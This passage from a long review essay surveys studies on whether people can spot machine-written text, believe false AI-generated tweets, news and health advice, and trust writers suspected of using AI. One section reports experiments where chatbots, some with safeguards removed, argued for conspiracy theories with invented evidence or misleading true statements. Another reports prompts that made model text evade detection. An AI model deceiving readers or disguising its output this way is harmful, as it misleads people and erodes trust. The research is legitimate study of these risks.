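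Someone reading alone can't take a majority vote, though, and individual results were less consistent. One of the five readers caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of the o1-pro articles, and none once o1-pro had the list of clues. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that tested Claude.

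Nine people are a small sample, but a larger project also found high accuracy among experienced readers. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 annotators on 16 datasets in nine languages and found an average accuracy of 87.6%. All the annotators were native speakers of the language they judged, and all were students or researchers working on language technology. The team chose such people to find the upper limit of human ability.

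Knowing the subject does not seem to be enough to identify machine-written text reliably. In a study by Fiedler and Döpke (2025), which Ramos includes, 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling German theses. They correctly identified 57% of the machine-written excerpts and 64% of the human-written ones.

It is less certain that practice creates the skill. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study used language models for work such as editing and copywriting, so they may already have been unusually attentive to wording. Training experiments could separate the two explanations, but their results conflict. Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training, and the best raised accuracy on GPT-3 to only 55%. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that participants improved by only 0.1% to 0.2% during the task. However, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*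 (2025) reports that targeted training with explicit feedback works. The training corrected participants' misconceptions about how machine text reads and made them better judges of their own ability.

Differences in practice may explain part of the conflict. Clark and colleagues' participants saw at most a few worked examples, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, whereas an editor who works with machine text every day may see thousands. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment were also told whether they were right, so their lack of improvement is harder to reconcile with the successful training. The profiles they judged may have contained too few reliable clues to learn from.

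### How the text and the task affect accuracy

Most of the tests by Wang and colleagues showed a human text and a machine text side by side and asked which one was human. That is easier than judging a single text, because the reader can compare the two. A standard model of perception gives a rough idea of how much easier. It assumes that each text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is, that these impressions vary randomly around one average for human texts and another for machine texts, and that the reader favors neither answer. Then

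accuracy on single texts = Φ(Φ⁻¹(accuracy on pairs)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, someone who is right about 88% of pairs would be right about 80% of single texts. People reading email or reviews rarely have a matching text for comparison.

Short texts also provide less evidence. Wang and colleagues showed Arabic tweets only one at a time, and the annotator's accuracy was 50.1%. For tweets in Gulf Arabic, this annotator recognised 81% of the human ones but only 27% of those by GPT-4o. Clark and colleagues also used short passages, while Russell and colleagues used articles of up to 1,000 words. But length does not help readers who don't know what to look for. In Jain (2026), another study that Ramos lists, 20 experienced oral surgeons read research manuscripts of about 2,500 words and correctly judged whether a human or a machine had written them 54%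 of the time.

Accuracy also varies by genre, but studies disagree about which genres are easier. Wang and colleagues' annotators were right about nearly all English peer reviews and Chinese question-and-answer posts. On Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, accuracy was 50.7% even with the human and machine versions side by side. The researchers think this is because models learn from so much Wikipedia text that they imitate it well. Yet Kalashnikova and colleagues found that structured and factual formats were easier to identify than more complex genres. Differences in language, model and annotators could all contribute to this disagreement.

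A more capable model is not always harder to recognise. An Italian annotator identified every news article by GPT-4o but only 88% of those by Anita, a much smaller model adapted to Italian. Other results suggest that more capable models are harder to recognise, since accuracy fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and one of Russell and colleagues' readers had trouble with o1-pro.

The instructions a model receives can matter as much. Wang and colleagues' annotators noticed that human texts contained more specific names, dates and figures, more cultural detail and more variation in length and tone. When they wrote prompts asking the models to imitate these qualities, average detection accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. Anyone who wants to pass off machine text as their own could write such a prompt.

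Some clues are even easier to remove, such as the bullet points and visible formatting symbols that often appeared in the study's machine texts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference in formatting may come from how the datasets stored human text, in which case that part would not help readers elsewhere. Other clues may disappear when a developer releases a new model. Russell and colleagues found that o1-pro favored the names of real people over invented ones, which made the Emily clue less useful within the same study. Since o1-pro dates from December 2024, their results can't show how well the same readers would do against current models.

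### Reading without a warning

Nearly all of these participants knew that some of the texts came from machines, and their only task was to find them. In *AI or human?*, Kober, Streit and Wood (2026) examined the effect of that knowledge. According to Ramos, 21 women had conversations with either an AI system or a human experimenter. Participants identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when warned that it might be an AI, and 52% of the time without a warning.

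The sample is too small for exact estimates, but a gap of 33 percentage points is too large to dismiss. People who don't suspect a machine have no reason to look for signs of one, and may not remember them when asked later. Even the participants without a warning eventually had to say whether a machine wrote the text, which people are usually not asked in everyday reading.

Ordinary readers also spend less effort than participants in these experiments. Russell and colleagues paid participants $2 per article and required a paragraph explaining each decision, and few people would write such an explanation when reading a restaurant review. The experiments mostly use texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, so they provide little evidence about the mixed texts that are common in AI-mediated communication, such as an email that a colleague drafted and a chatbot polished.

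The half-and-half mixture is also a problem, because a larger share of an equally skilled reader's accusations will be false when machine texts are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 articles are machine-written, and that a reader performs as well as the experienced group did in the first round. This reader will catch about 46 of the machine articles but will also flag about 31 of the 950 human ones, so about two in five accusations will be false. If 500 of the articles were machine-written, the reader would flag about 464 of them and 17 human ones, so only about one accusation in 28 would be false.

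In other ways, a laboratory test is harder than ordinary reading. Outside the laboratory, people may know how a friend usually writes, and they can look up a stranger's name or ask a question. Participants who are shown an unfamiliar text without its context have none of these aids.

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for readers who suspected AI authorship without a researcher asking them about it. The study covers 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and 4.4% of the reviews passed the threshold for suspicion. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and about 3% for the other seven categories combined.

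These figures are not estimates of how many readers suspect AI, because Dibia sampled unhappy reviewers and chose the reviews that other customers had found most helpful. Readers may also suspect AI without mentioning it. The rate for books on generative AI may be high because the subject puts the idea in readers' minds, or because those books contain more machine-written text. Dibia could not establish who had written the books, so nobody knows how often the reviewers were right.

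Some reviewers apparently used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. Others gave evidence that did not depend on style, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Such evidence helped give gardening books the second-highest rate, at 5.7%, although their subject has nothing to do with AI. The book that attracted the most suspicion had an average rating of 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews said that AI had written it.

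## Experiments on whether readers believe false machine-written text

Readers who can't tell that a machine wrote a text may still notice that it is false. Researchers test this by measuring either veracity judgment (whether participants think a text is true) or belief change (how much more or less strongly they believe something after reading a text or talking to a chatbot). The two measures can give different results, because a person can accept a false report of an event without changing any wider opinion. In most of these experiments, the researchers asked a model to write the falsehoods, so the results apply more directly to disinformation than to hallucination.

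### News stories and tweets

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments with news text generated by GPT-2. The first compared readers' impressions of GPT-2's text and an original story, the second examined the influence of party loyalty, and the third compared GPT-2 models of different sizes. Partisanship affected how credible people found a story, but reading the text did little to change their views on foreign policy.

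Later work found more influence on readers. Michigan Public (2023) reported that researchers at Stanford and Georgetown had used a predecessor of ChatGPT to write stories that swayed American readers almost as much as real Russian and Iranian propaganda. A better model or the type of text could explain the difference. Propagandists write to change opinions, whereas readers can believe a news story without changing their policy views.

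Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, compared false tweets written by GPT-3 with false tweets written by people. They told GPT-3 to write accurate and false tweets on eleven topics that attract misinformation, such as vaccines, 5G and homeopathy for cancer, and collected accurate and false tweets from real users on the same topics. The final set had 220 tweets, 55 of each kind, and 697 people judged whether tweets from the set were true.

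| Author of the tweets | True tweets believed | False tweets believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 72% | 8% | 64 points |
| GPT-3 | 84% | 11% | 73 points |

Participants believed GPT-3's false tweets slightly more often than people's false tweets, which supports the fear that fluent false text misleads readers. But they believed GPT-3's true tweets much more often than people's true tweets, so they were better at telling true from false when GPT-3 had written the tweets. They also judged GPT-3's tweets faster, in about 20 seconds compared with 26. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may write more clearly than the average Twitter user.

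The topics made the task easier than it would often be in practice. Most adults have heard that the Earth is not flat and that antibiotics don't cure viral infections, so they could reject a false tweet from memory, however well GPT-3 had written it. The researchers also excluded tweets that didn't follow their instructions, including those from the 22 of 102 attempts in which GPT-3 failed to produce disinformation.

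### Doubting what is true

Most of the mistakes in that experiment were about true tweets. Participants judged 91% of the false tweets correctly but only 78% of the true ones. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found the same tendency with machine-written news. On their website, JudgeGPT, 504 people made 2,438 judgments of news fragments, rating each on a scale from fake to legitimate. A rating counted as correct if it fell on the right side of the midpoint. Participants correctly rated 75.1% of the false machine-written items and 65.8% of the true ones.

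Participants therefore believed about a quarter of the false items and doubted about a third of the true ones. This tendency towards doubt is moderate, because under the standard model of perception a reader with the same ability and no preference for either answer would get about 71% of each kind right. But it would do considerable harm where false items are rare. If 50 of 1,000 news items were false, a reader with these error rates would reject 38 false items and 325 true ones, so about nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. Of the items the reader accepted, 98% would be true, compared with 95% for someone who believed everything.

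People would probably be less suspicious if they expected few falsehoods. Asking website visitors whether each item is fake warns them that some may be, and truth-default theory would predict more belief when nobody asks. The paper gives no matching figures for true and false items by human writers, so its results don't show that machine-written text makes people unusually suspicious. Spitale and colleagues give these figures, and their participants doubted true tweets by people more often than true tweets by GPT-3.

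*Interrupting the Chain*, from August 2026, is not independent of *Can Humans Tell?*, published by Loth and colleagues in April. Both papers cite the same archived dataset. The August paper's counts of judgments for six language models add up to 2,355, exactly the total implied by the April paper's comparison of models. Most or all of the judgments of machine text are therefore probably the same, although one paper reports 504 participants and the other 1,054. Combining the two as separate studies would count the same evidence twice.

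That total leaves at most 83 judgments of human-written items in the August paper. Loth and colleagues report 68.1% accuracy for false content overall and 75.1% for false machine-written content. These figures are hard to reconcile, because almost 97% of the judgments concerned machine text. The 68.1% may cover true items as well.

The paper reports that judgments taking longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about whether a text was true 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. Accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over participants' first ten judgments to 60.9% over judgments 21 to 30. But participants made fewer than five judgments each on average, so only a small and unusually persistent group can have made that many. The researchers call both results exploratory.

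### Which readers resist

Findings differ on whether people familiar with fake news are better at judging truth. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier report from the same website with 154 participants and 918 judgments, found that people who called themselves familiar with fake news judged truth somewhat better (a correlation of 0.29). The April paper gives the same figure. In the August paper, familiarity correlated with greater suspicion (0.20) but hardly at all with accuracy (below 0.12). If the August result is right, familiar readers mostly doubted more, whether or not an item was false.

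The August result deserves more weight, partly because the April correlations do not seem to come from the full sample. All three main correlations in the April paper match those in the January paper to two decimal places. One of them, between political extremity and accuracy in judging the source, is −0.10. With 1,054 people, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time, but the April paper reports 12%, which fits a sample of about 240.

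Averages can also hide differences between readers. The April paper sorts participants into "Skeptics", who doubted most items, and "Believers", who trusted most. The January paper, which appears to use an early part of the same data, found a third group that followed no consistent pattern. The statistic the April paper used to choose the number of groups can't select fewer than two, so the split does not prove that readers come in two types.

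A different trait, intellectual humility, or awareness that one's own beliefs could be wrong, may be more useful. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) measured this trait in 99 Polish university students with statements such as "My sources of health information may not be the best". Each student then read one of three conversations in which an AI assistant advised a user about exercise and mental health.

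GPT-4 wrote all three conversations in the same length and format and a similar tone. One was accurate. Another made unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third invented its biology, including a claim that contracting muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign pathways in the brain. On a seven-point scale, students rated the credibility of the accurate conversation at 5.30, the moderately false one at 3.73 and the strongly false one at 3.36. They noticed the weak content despite the good writing, but 3.73 is only slightly below the middle of the scale, and that conversation's advice could lead a depressed person to give up treatment.

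Humbler students gave lower ratings to the two false conversations (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility was almost unrelated to ratings of the accurate one (−0.04). This is better than general suspicion, which would have lowered all three ratings. Students who recognised that AI was involved found the conversations about as credible as students who thought two people were talking (4.11 versus 4.18).

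With 33 students per conversation, these correlations are imprecise. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the accurate and strongly false conversations 7% of the time. Combining the two false conversations gave a clearer result, but Rządeczka and colleagues still call their claim suggestive rather than conclusive. They did not measure health knowledge, so the humbler students may have known more about health.

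They also conclude that readers notice pseudoscience without grading how bad it is, because the ratings for the two false conversations did not differ significantly. The sample is too small for that conclusion. With groups of 33, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, not the 80% the paper reports, and it used only one conversation of each kind.

### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

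Unlike a static text, a chatbot can answer a reader's doubts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, by Thomas Costello and colleagues, tests what happens when someone uses this ability to mislead people. The July 2026 version reports four studies with 3,996 American adults.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. Except in Study 3, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the conversation usually lasted five to ten minutes. They then rated the theory again.

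| Study | Model | Participants | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | 14 points | 12 points |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 12 points | 13 points |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 5 points | 11 points |

*Changes are rounded.*

In Study 1, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to carry out almost any request. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for it and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it. Standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference.

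The gap of nearly 26 points between the groups in Study 1 must come from what the chatbots argued, because participants were otherwise alike. But none of the studies included a group that had a conversation with no attempt at persuasion, so it is less certain how much of the gap is a rise in belief and how much is a fall. Thinking about a theory for several minutes might itself move belief in one direction. Although the average changes were equal in size, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 8% that far.

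Some of the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues use as stand-ins for poorly supported claims may be true, so a rise in belief is not always a move towards falsehood. One common choice was the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is far more plausible than a faked Moon landing. The researchers also chose undecided people, whom a chatbot could most easily push either way. Firm believers and confirmed skeptics might have barely changed their views.

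Participants rated the promoting chatbot, which misled them, more highly than the debunking one. In Study 1 they reported learning more new information from it (6.15 versus 5.14 on a ten-point scale) and found it more collaborative, and Study 2 gave similar results. The July version reports this preference in its abstract, the results of the first two studies and the discussion, but a sentence about pooled results just before the discussion reports the opposite. That sentence probably reverses the two chatbots, since the figures for the individual studies support the abstract.

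The researchers corrected the false claims afterwards. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. They then talked to another chatbot, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In Study 1 this lowered belief by about 18 points, to below its starting level. The beliefs were new, and the correction was immediate, detailed and tailored to each person. Someone who picks up a falsehood online will rarely get this kind of correction, and may have repeated the claim to others before any correction arrives.

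### Accurate claims and misleading arguments

In Study 3 the researchers no longer let the chatbot invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. Participants were not randomised between the studies, and those in Study 3 were younger (48 on average, compared with 59 in the first two studies). But age alone would not easily explain why promotion became less effective and debunking did not.

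Some of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot did not really argue for the theory. Often it began by promoting the theory, then brought in accurate information and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. Without them, belief rose by roughly 8 points, about two thirds of the rise in Study 2. The instruction therefore worked partly by making the chatbot less persuasive and partly by making it stop arguing for the theory.

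Costello and colleagues used an AI system with web search to score the chatbots' factual claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The average for promoting conversations rose from 77 in Study 2 to 90 in Study 3, close to the 91 for debunking conversations. The chatbots could still mislead people through what researchers call *paltering*, which includes choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context, and combining true statements in ways that imply a false conclusion.

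Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was effective even when the chatbot was free to lie. In Study 1, belief rose by 13.4 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, almost exactly the average for all such conversations. Accurate conversations may have differed in other ways, such as the theory under discussion, but invented evidence seems to have added little. Conspiracy theories usually involve some real anomalies and government secrets, which a chatbot can use to argue for them.

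Study 4 tested four newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) with their developers' usual safeguards. The instructions again allowed invented evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, but the other three did not. A refusal is a stronger protection than an accuracy instruction because it also prevents the model from misleading people with true statements. GPT-5.2's results show that a developer can build a widely used model that usually refuses, but an operator can still choose a different model.

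### From deliberate deception to accidental error

The chatbots in these studies had a goal, chose evidence to suit it and answered objections, so the 13.6-point rise doesn't estimate how a hallucination affects its reader. A wrong date in a summary isn't part of an attempt to persuade, and the reader may accept it without thinking about it. The reader may also have no earlier belief to change, since few people have an opinion about when a minor official took office until they read an answer.

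Readers' accuracy on false news is also a poor guide to how well they spot false answers to their questions. Readers who need an answer usually lack the knowledge to reject a false one, and Loth and colleagues checked their machine-written items for factual consistency to keep hallucinations out of the test. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study, who could seldom solve the exam problems themselves, accepted about 53% of the model's wrong answers. That is roughly twice the share of false machine-written news that JudgeGPT's visitors believed. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the higher rate is consistent with prior knowledge helping readers reject false text.

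The accuracy instruction is also likely to do less for hallucinations. It helped in Study 3 because GPT-4o could avoid many of the false claims it had made when allowed to invent evidence. An instruction to be accurate can't supply a birthday the model never learned, though it might encourage the model to abstain. The instruction raised the debunking chatbots' average accuracy score only from 89 to 91, perhaps because most of their remaining errors were not deliberate, although the scoring system may also have made mistakes. Refusing requests to deceive also doesn't prevent errors that the model fails to detect.

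The findings on correction probably apply better to hallucinations. Participants gave up new false beliefs when someone showed them what was wrong, and this doesn't seem to depend on why the falsehood was there. But often nobody knows that a hallucination needs correcting. In the conspiracy studies, the researchers had the transcripts and knew exactly which participants had heard false claims.

Accidental errors should be easier to deal with than paltering (misleading people with true statements) in one respect, because someone can check a hallucinated date or court case against a record. A checker who examined each statement in a paltering conversation might find nothing to correct.

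## Experiments on what suspicion of AI does to trust

Suspicion of AI could lower trust in more than one way. Readers might trust a particular writer less because they think a machine wrote that person's message. They might trust all messages less, including those from careful and honest people, which is the general distrust that Weidinger and colleagues warned of. Or they might shift their trust from strangers to sources they already know, as Simon and Altay expect. Most experiments measure only trust in a particular writer or message, which is the easiest of these to test.

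### The Replicant Effect

The first experiments came before ChatGPT. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed Americans the profiles of Airbnb hosts and asked them to rate each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. People had written all the profiles, so the experiments tested beliefs about AI rather than the quality of its writing.

In the first study, some of the 389 participants heard that an AI system had written every profile. They trusted the hosts as much as participants who thought the hosts had written their own profiles, with an average trust score of 66.6 in both groups. In the second study, participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. The researchers named this the *Replicant Effect*, after the artificial humans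 in the film *Blade Runner*.

Participants in the second study may have suspected AI because they already disliked a host. For the third study, the researchers therefore chose profiles that other people had rated as AI-like or human-like, and randomly assigned 208 new participants to four groups.

| What participants believed | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
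| AI wrote some (no labels) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| AI wrote some (AI-like profiles labeled) | 71.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| AI wrote some (participants judged the source first) | 69.4 | 66.2 | 67.8 |

*Trust in the host out of 100, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.*

The first group trusted AI-like profiles slightly more than human-like ones, but this lead disappeared in every group that expected a mixture. Labels lowered trust in the AI-like profiles by 4.4 points relative to the human-like profiles. Trust in the human-like profiles did not fall, and average trust stayed within a point of the first group's, except among participants who had to judge each profile's source first. Their average was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The Replicant Effect therefore concerns trust in particular hosts, and the study found no clear sign of general distrust.

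Participants complained that AI-written profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, and some thought that hosts who used AI were lazy. They rarely complained that the profiles might be inaccurate. If every host uses the same AI system, readers can't tell lazy hosts from diligent ones by whether they used it, which may be why the first study found no effect. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI help becomes normal.

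### What disclosure costs the writer

The penalty persisted in 2025. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who consistently put less trust in people and firms that disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it.

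In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann explain that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less legitimate when AI does some of it. A positive view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, so the researchers suggest that disclosing it may be better.

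That advice depends on how likely exposure is. Let *d* be the trust a person loses by disclosing, *e* the larger loss from exposure and *p* the chance of exposure. A person who stays silent loses *p* × *e* on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* < *d*/*e*. If disclosure lowers trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30% (a figure invented for illustration), staying silent loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 60%. Most readers are poor at telling whether AI wrote a text, so the chance will often be far lower than that. The penalty therefore falls mainly on honest users and gives them a reason to stop disclosing.

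A label disclosing AI use may also change what readers infer from a message without making them think badly of the sender. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 399 people about imaginary messages and found that they treated labeled ones as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Someone who receives a thoughtful apology with an AI label can't tell how much of the thought was the sender's. By the same reasoning, a labeled insult should count less against its sender.

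The Airbnb experiments partly support this account. In the second study, each additional point of suspicion on a six-point scale lowered trust in a host by 2.5 points if the profile sounded trustworthy, but by only about 0.8 if it sounded untrustworthy. If readers had merely ignored profiles they suspected, suspicion would have raised trust in the hosts whose profiles sounded untrustworthy. It lowered trust in them too, so readers also seem to have some dislike of AI use itself.

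### Labels and belief in the message

Readers can think less of a writer and still believe the message. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility*, found that AI labels did not significantly affect belief. They showed 800 people in China accurate and false health news and food advertisements. Half saw a notice on each item saying that AI had generated it. Average credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.69 with the label and 4.73 without it.

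The study was large enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, or 4%, which is much smaller than the drops Schilke and Reimann found in trust in people. But the labels slightly reduced willingness to share accurate items and slightly increased willingness to share false ones, the opposite of what a platform would want.

The paper describes the experiment as randomized, but the researchers filled the labeled group before recruiting the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Participants may also have been used to such labels, since Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, began requiring them in 2023. Some may not have noticed the label.

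Other studies did find an effect on belief. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that the label lowers belief in headlines even when they are true or written by people, because readers assume AI wrote them entirely. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two earlier experiments, published in 2022, in which disclosing AI authorship lowered trust in news. Differences in wording, country and type of content could explain why these findings conflict with Li and Yang's. None of these results establishes general distrust, because they concern belief in labeled items.

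Knowing the source for certain may sometimes help. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with expertise in machine learning to judge summaries of research papers. The researchers told some readers whether a person had written each summary, a language model had generated it, or a model had edited a person's version. The others had to guess, and were right 35 times out of 98, about what you would expect by chance with three options.

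| Type of summary | Trust when readers had to guess | Trust when readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

*Scale from −2 to 2.*

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in model-generated summaries, but the rise from 0.51 to 0.54 is negligible. A more interesting result is that readers who had to guess had low trust in human-written summaries. These readers thought AI involvement was likely in all three types of summary, so undeserved suspicion may have lowered their trust in human authors. This roughly matches the erosion claim, but with about 35 readers in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

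### Writers wrongly suspected

Suspicion of AI use does the most harm to people who have not used AI. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) ran three experiments in which American participants assessed fictional freelance writers. Each writer had a name, a photograph and a press release. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half to sound more like AI by adding wordy descriptions and replacing common words with rarer ones.

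Depending on the group, participants thought AI had probably or definitely written 35% to 42% of the samples. All of these suspicions were false. When participants suspected AI, they rated the samples lower for quality, and their stated likelihood of hiring the writer fell from 70–80 to about 40 out of 100.

Suspicion probably did not cause all of that drop. Participants who thought a press release was bad may have blamed AI for it. The researchers randomly assigned the edited style but not suspicion, and wordy writing can put off an employer whoever wrote it. In the Airbnb study, participants who judged the source first gave hosts 78 points when they were certain a person had written the profile and 62 when they were certain AI had. That 16-point gap is nearly four times the 4.4-point drop that a label caused in the randomised comparison.

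The experiments also tested whether participants suspected some groups of writers more than others. Participants suspected 42% of samples attributed to men and 35% of those attributed to women. The difference between white and Black writers (40% versus 37%) was small enough to be due to chance. Participants were more suspicious of writers with East Asian names and photographs than of white writers (42% versus 35%), but this difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for writing style.

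Participants did not penalise one group more than another for the same level of suspicion, but a group suspected more often would still lose more overall. If suspicion alone lowered a writer's chance of being hired by 35 percentage points, a group suspected 7 percentage points more often would lose about 2.5 points more on average. This is an upper estimate, because some of the 35 points must come from the quality of the writing.

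These experiments measure trust in individual writers. Participants knew that some writers might have used AI, so the experiments can't show how often employers become suspicious on their own.

### AI help that nobody mentions

AI help can make a writer seem more trustworthy when readers don't know about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. A language model then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their views. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved.

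AI help made the paragraphs seem 23 points more informative and 10 points clearer on 100-point scales, and made the writers seem 8 points more confident. It also made the writers seem better educated, richer and more extreme in their political views. Writers objected to some of these changes, especially seeming more extreme. Yet they edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

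The researchers then tested whether these impressions affected what readers did with real money. In a *trust game*, one player receives some money and decides how much to send to another. The second player receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Sending more indicates more trust. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence in each of four rounds and paired them with the writers of different paragraphs.

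Readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.6 pence more on average. The difference was 0.6 pence when AI had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.5 pence when it had changed that a lot. The researchers used equal numbers of both kinds of paragraph, so the average is not an estimate for AI-assisted writing in general. The game also measured how much readers trusted the writers, not whether the writers deserved it. A reader profits only if the writer returns more than a third of the tripled sum, and an AI-polished paragraph is poor evidence that the writer will.

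In other trust games, players send messages before play. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, the second player could write to the first asking for trust. According to the title, AI help made this more efficient, but efficiency takes account of effort and doesn't necessarily mean the messages earned more trust. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication*, apparently an earlier version, describes two studies with 1,637 people in total. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues let some players use promises written by ChatGPT, and confirmed that communication in general increases both trust and trustworthiness.

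A larger experiment tested a different use of AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 3,552 people played economic games, and trust and cooperation fell when a language model could make decisions for a player. People who object to a machine deciding whether to return their money may still accept its help with a message.

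In the newest experiment, revising posts with AI had no measurable effect on trust. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models revise six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 (*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*). They showed 214 people a mixture of original and revised posts, without labelling them or mentioning AI. Trust in the revised posts was 0.02 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.13), so any average effect is likely to be small.

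The researchers attribute this to readers' inability to notice the revisions. When asked later which posts AI had altered, participants were right only 49% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the share of altered posts, which was three quarters. Excluding "don't know" answers, participants suspected 50% of the altered posts and only 25% of the original ones. They could recognise some AI help when asked to look for it, but on average they had not trusted the altered posts less before being asked.

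This fits the truth-default, since nothing had prompted participants to be suspicious. Some may have wondered about AI anyway. Those who later said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI had rated the altered posts slightly lower, but they said so only after the researchers had brought up AI.

Trust also varied with the instructions given to the models, which the average doesn't show. Participants trusted a post 0.23 points more when the researchers had asked a model to fit it to LinkedIn and add a new idea than when they had asked only for the post to be refined. Nobody had checked whether the added ideas were true, and readers couldn't tell which ideas came from the author.

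### General distrust or a shift to known sources

To test for general distrust, researchers must measure trust in sources that nobody has accused of using AI. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) did this for news by testing whether information about generative AI helps readers tell real news from false or just makes them more likely to think news is false. It found that such information made news less believable.

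*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Showing readers how hard it is to recognise AI-generated images reportedly lowered their trust in news, but they then visited the newspaper's website more often, a possible shift towards a source they knew. The experiment used images, not text, so its results apply to machine-written articles only by analogy.

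The researchers invited subscribers and website visitors to take a short quiz in February and March 2025. More than 17,000 people took part, 94% of them subscribers. Half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The other half saw only real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) give fuller results in a presentation with the same title. Participants got 28% of the AI questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, and 88% of the geography questions.

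The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered an overall index of trust in news outlets and social media by 0.1. That fall in trust would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Trust in individual outlets, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, fell by about half as much.

| Outlet or platform | Trust in the comparison group (0 to 3) | Change after the AI quiz |
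|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.02 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.02 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.05 |
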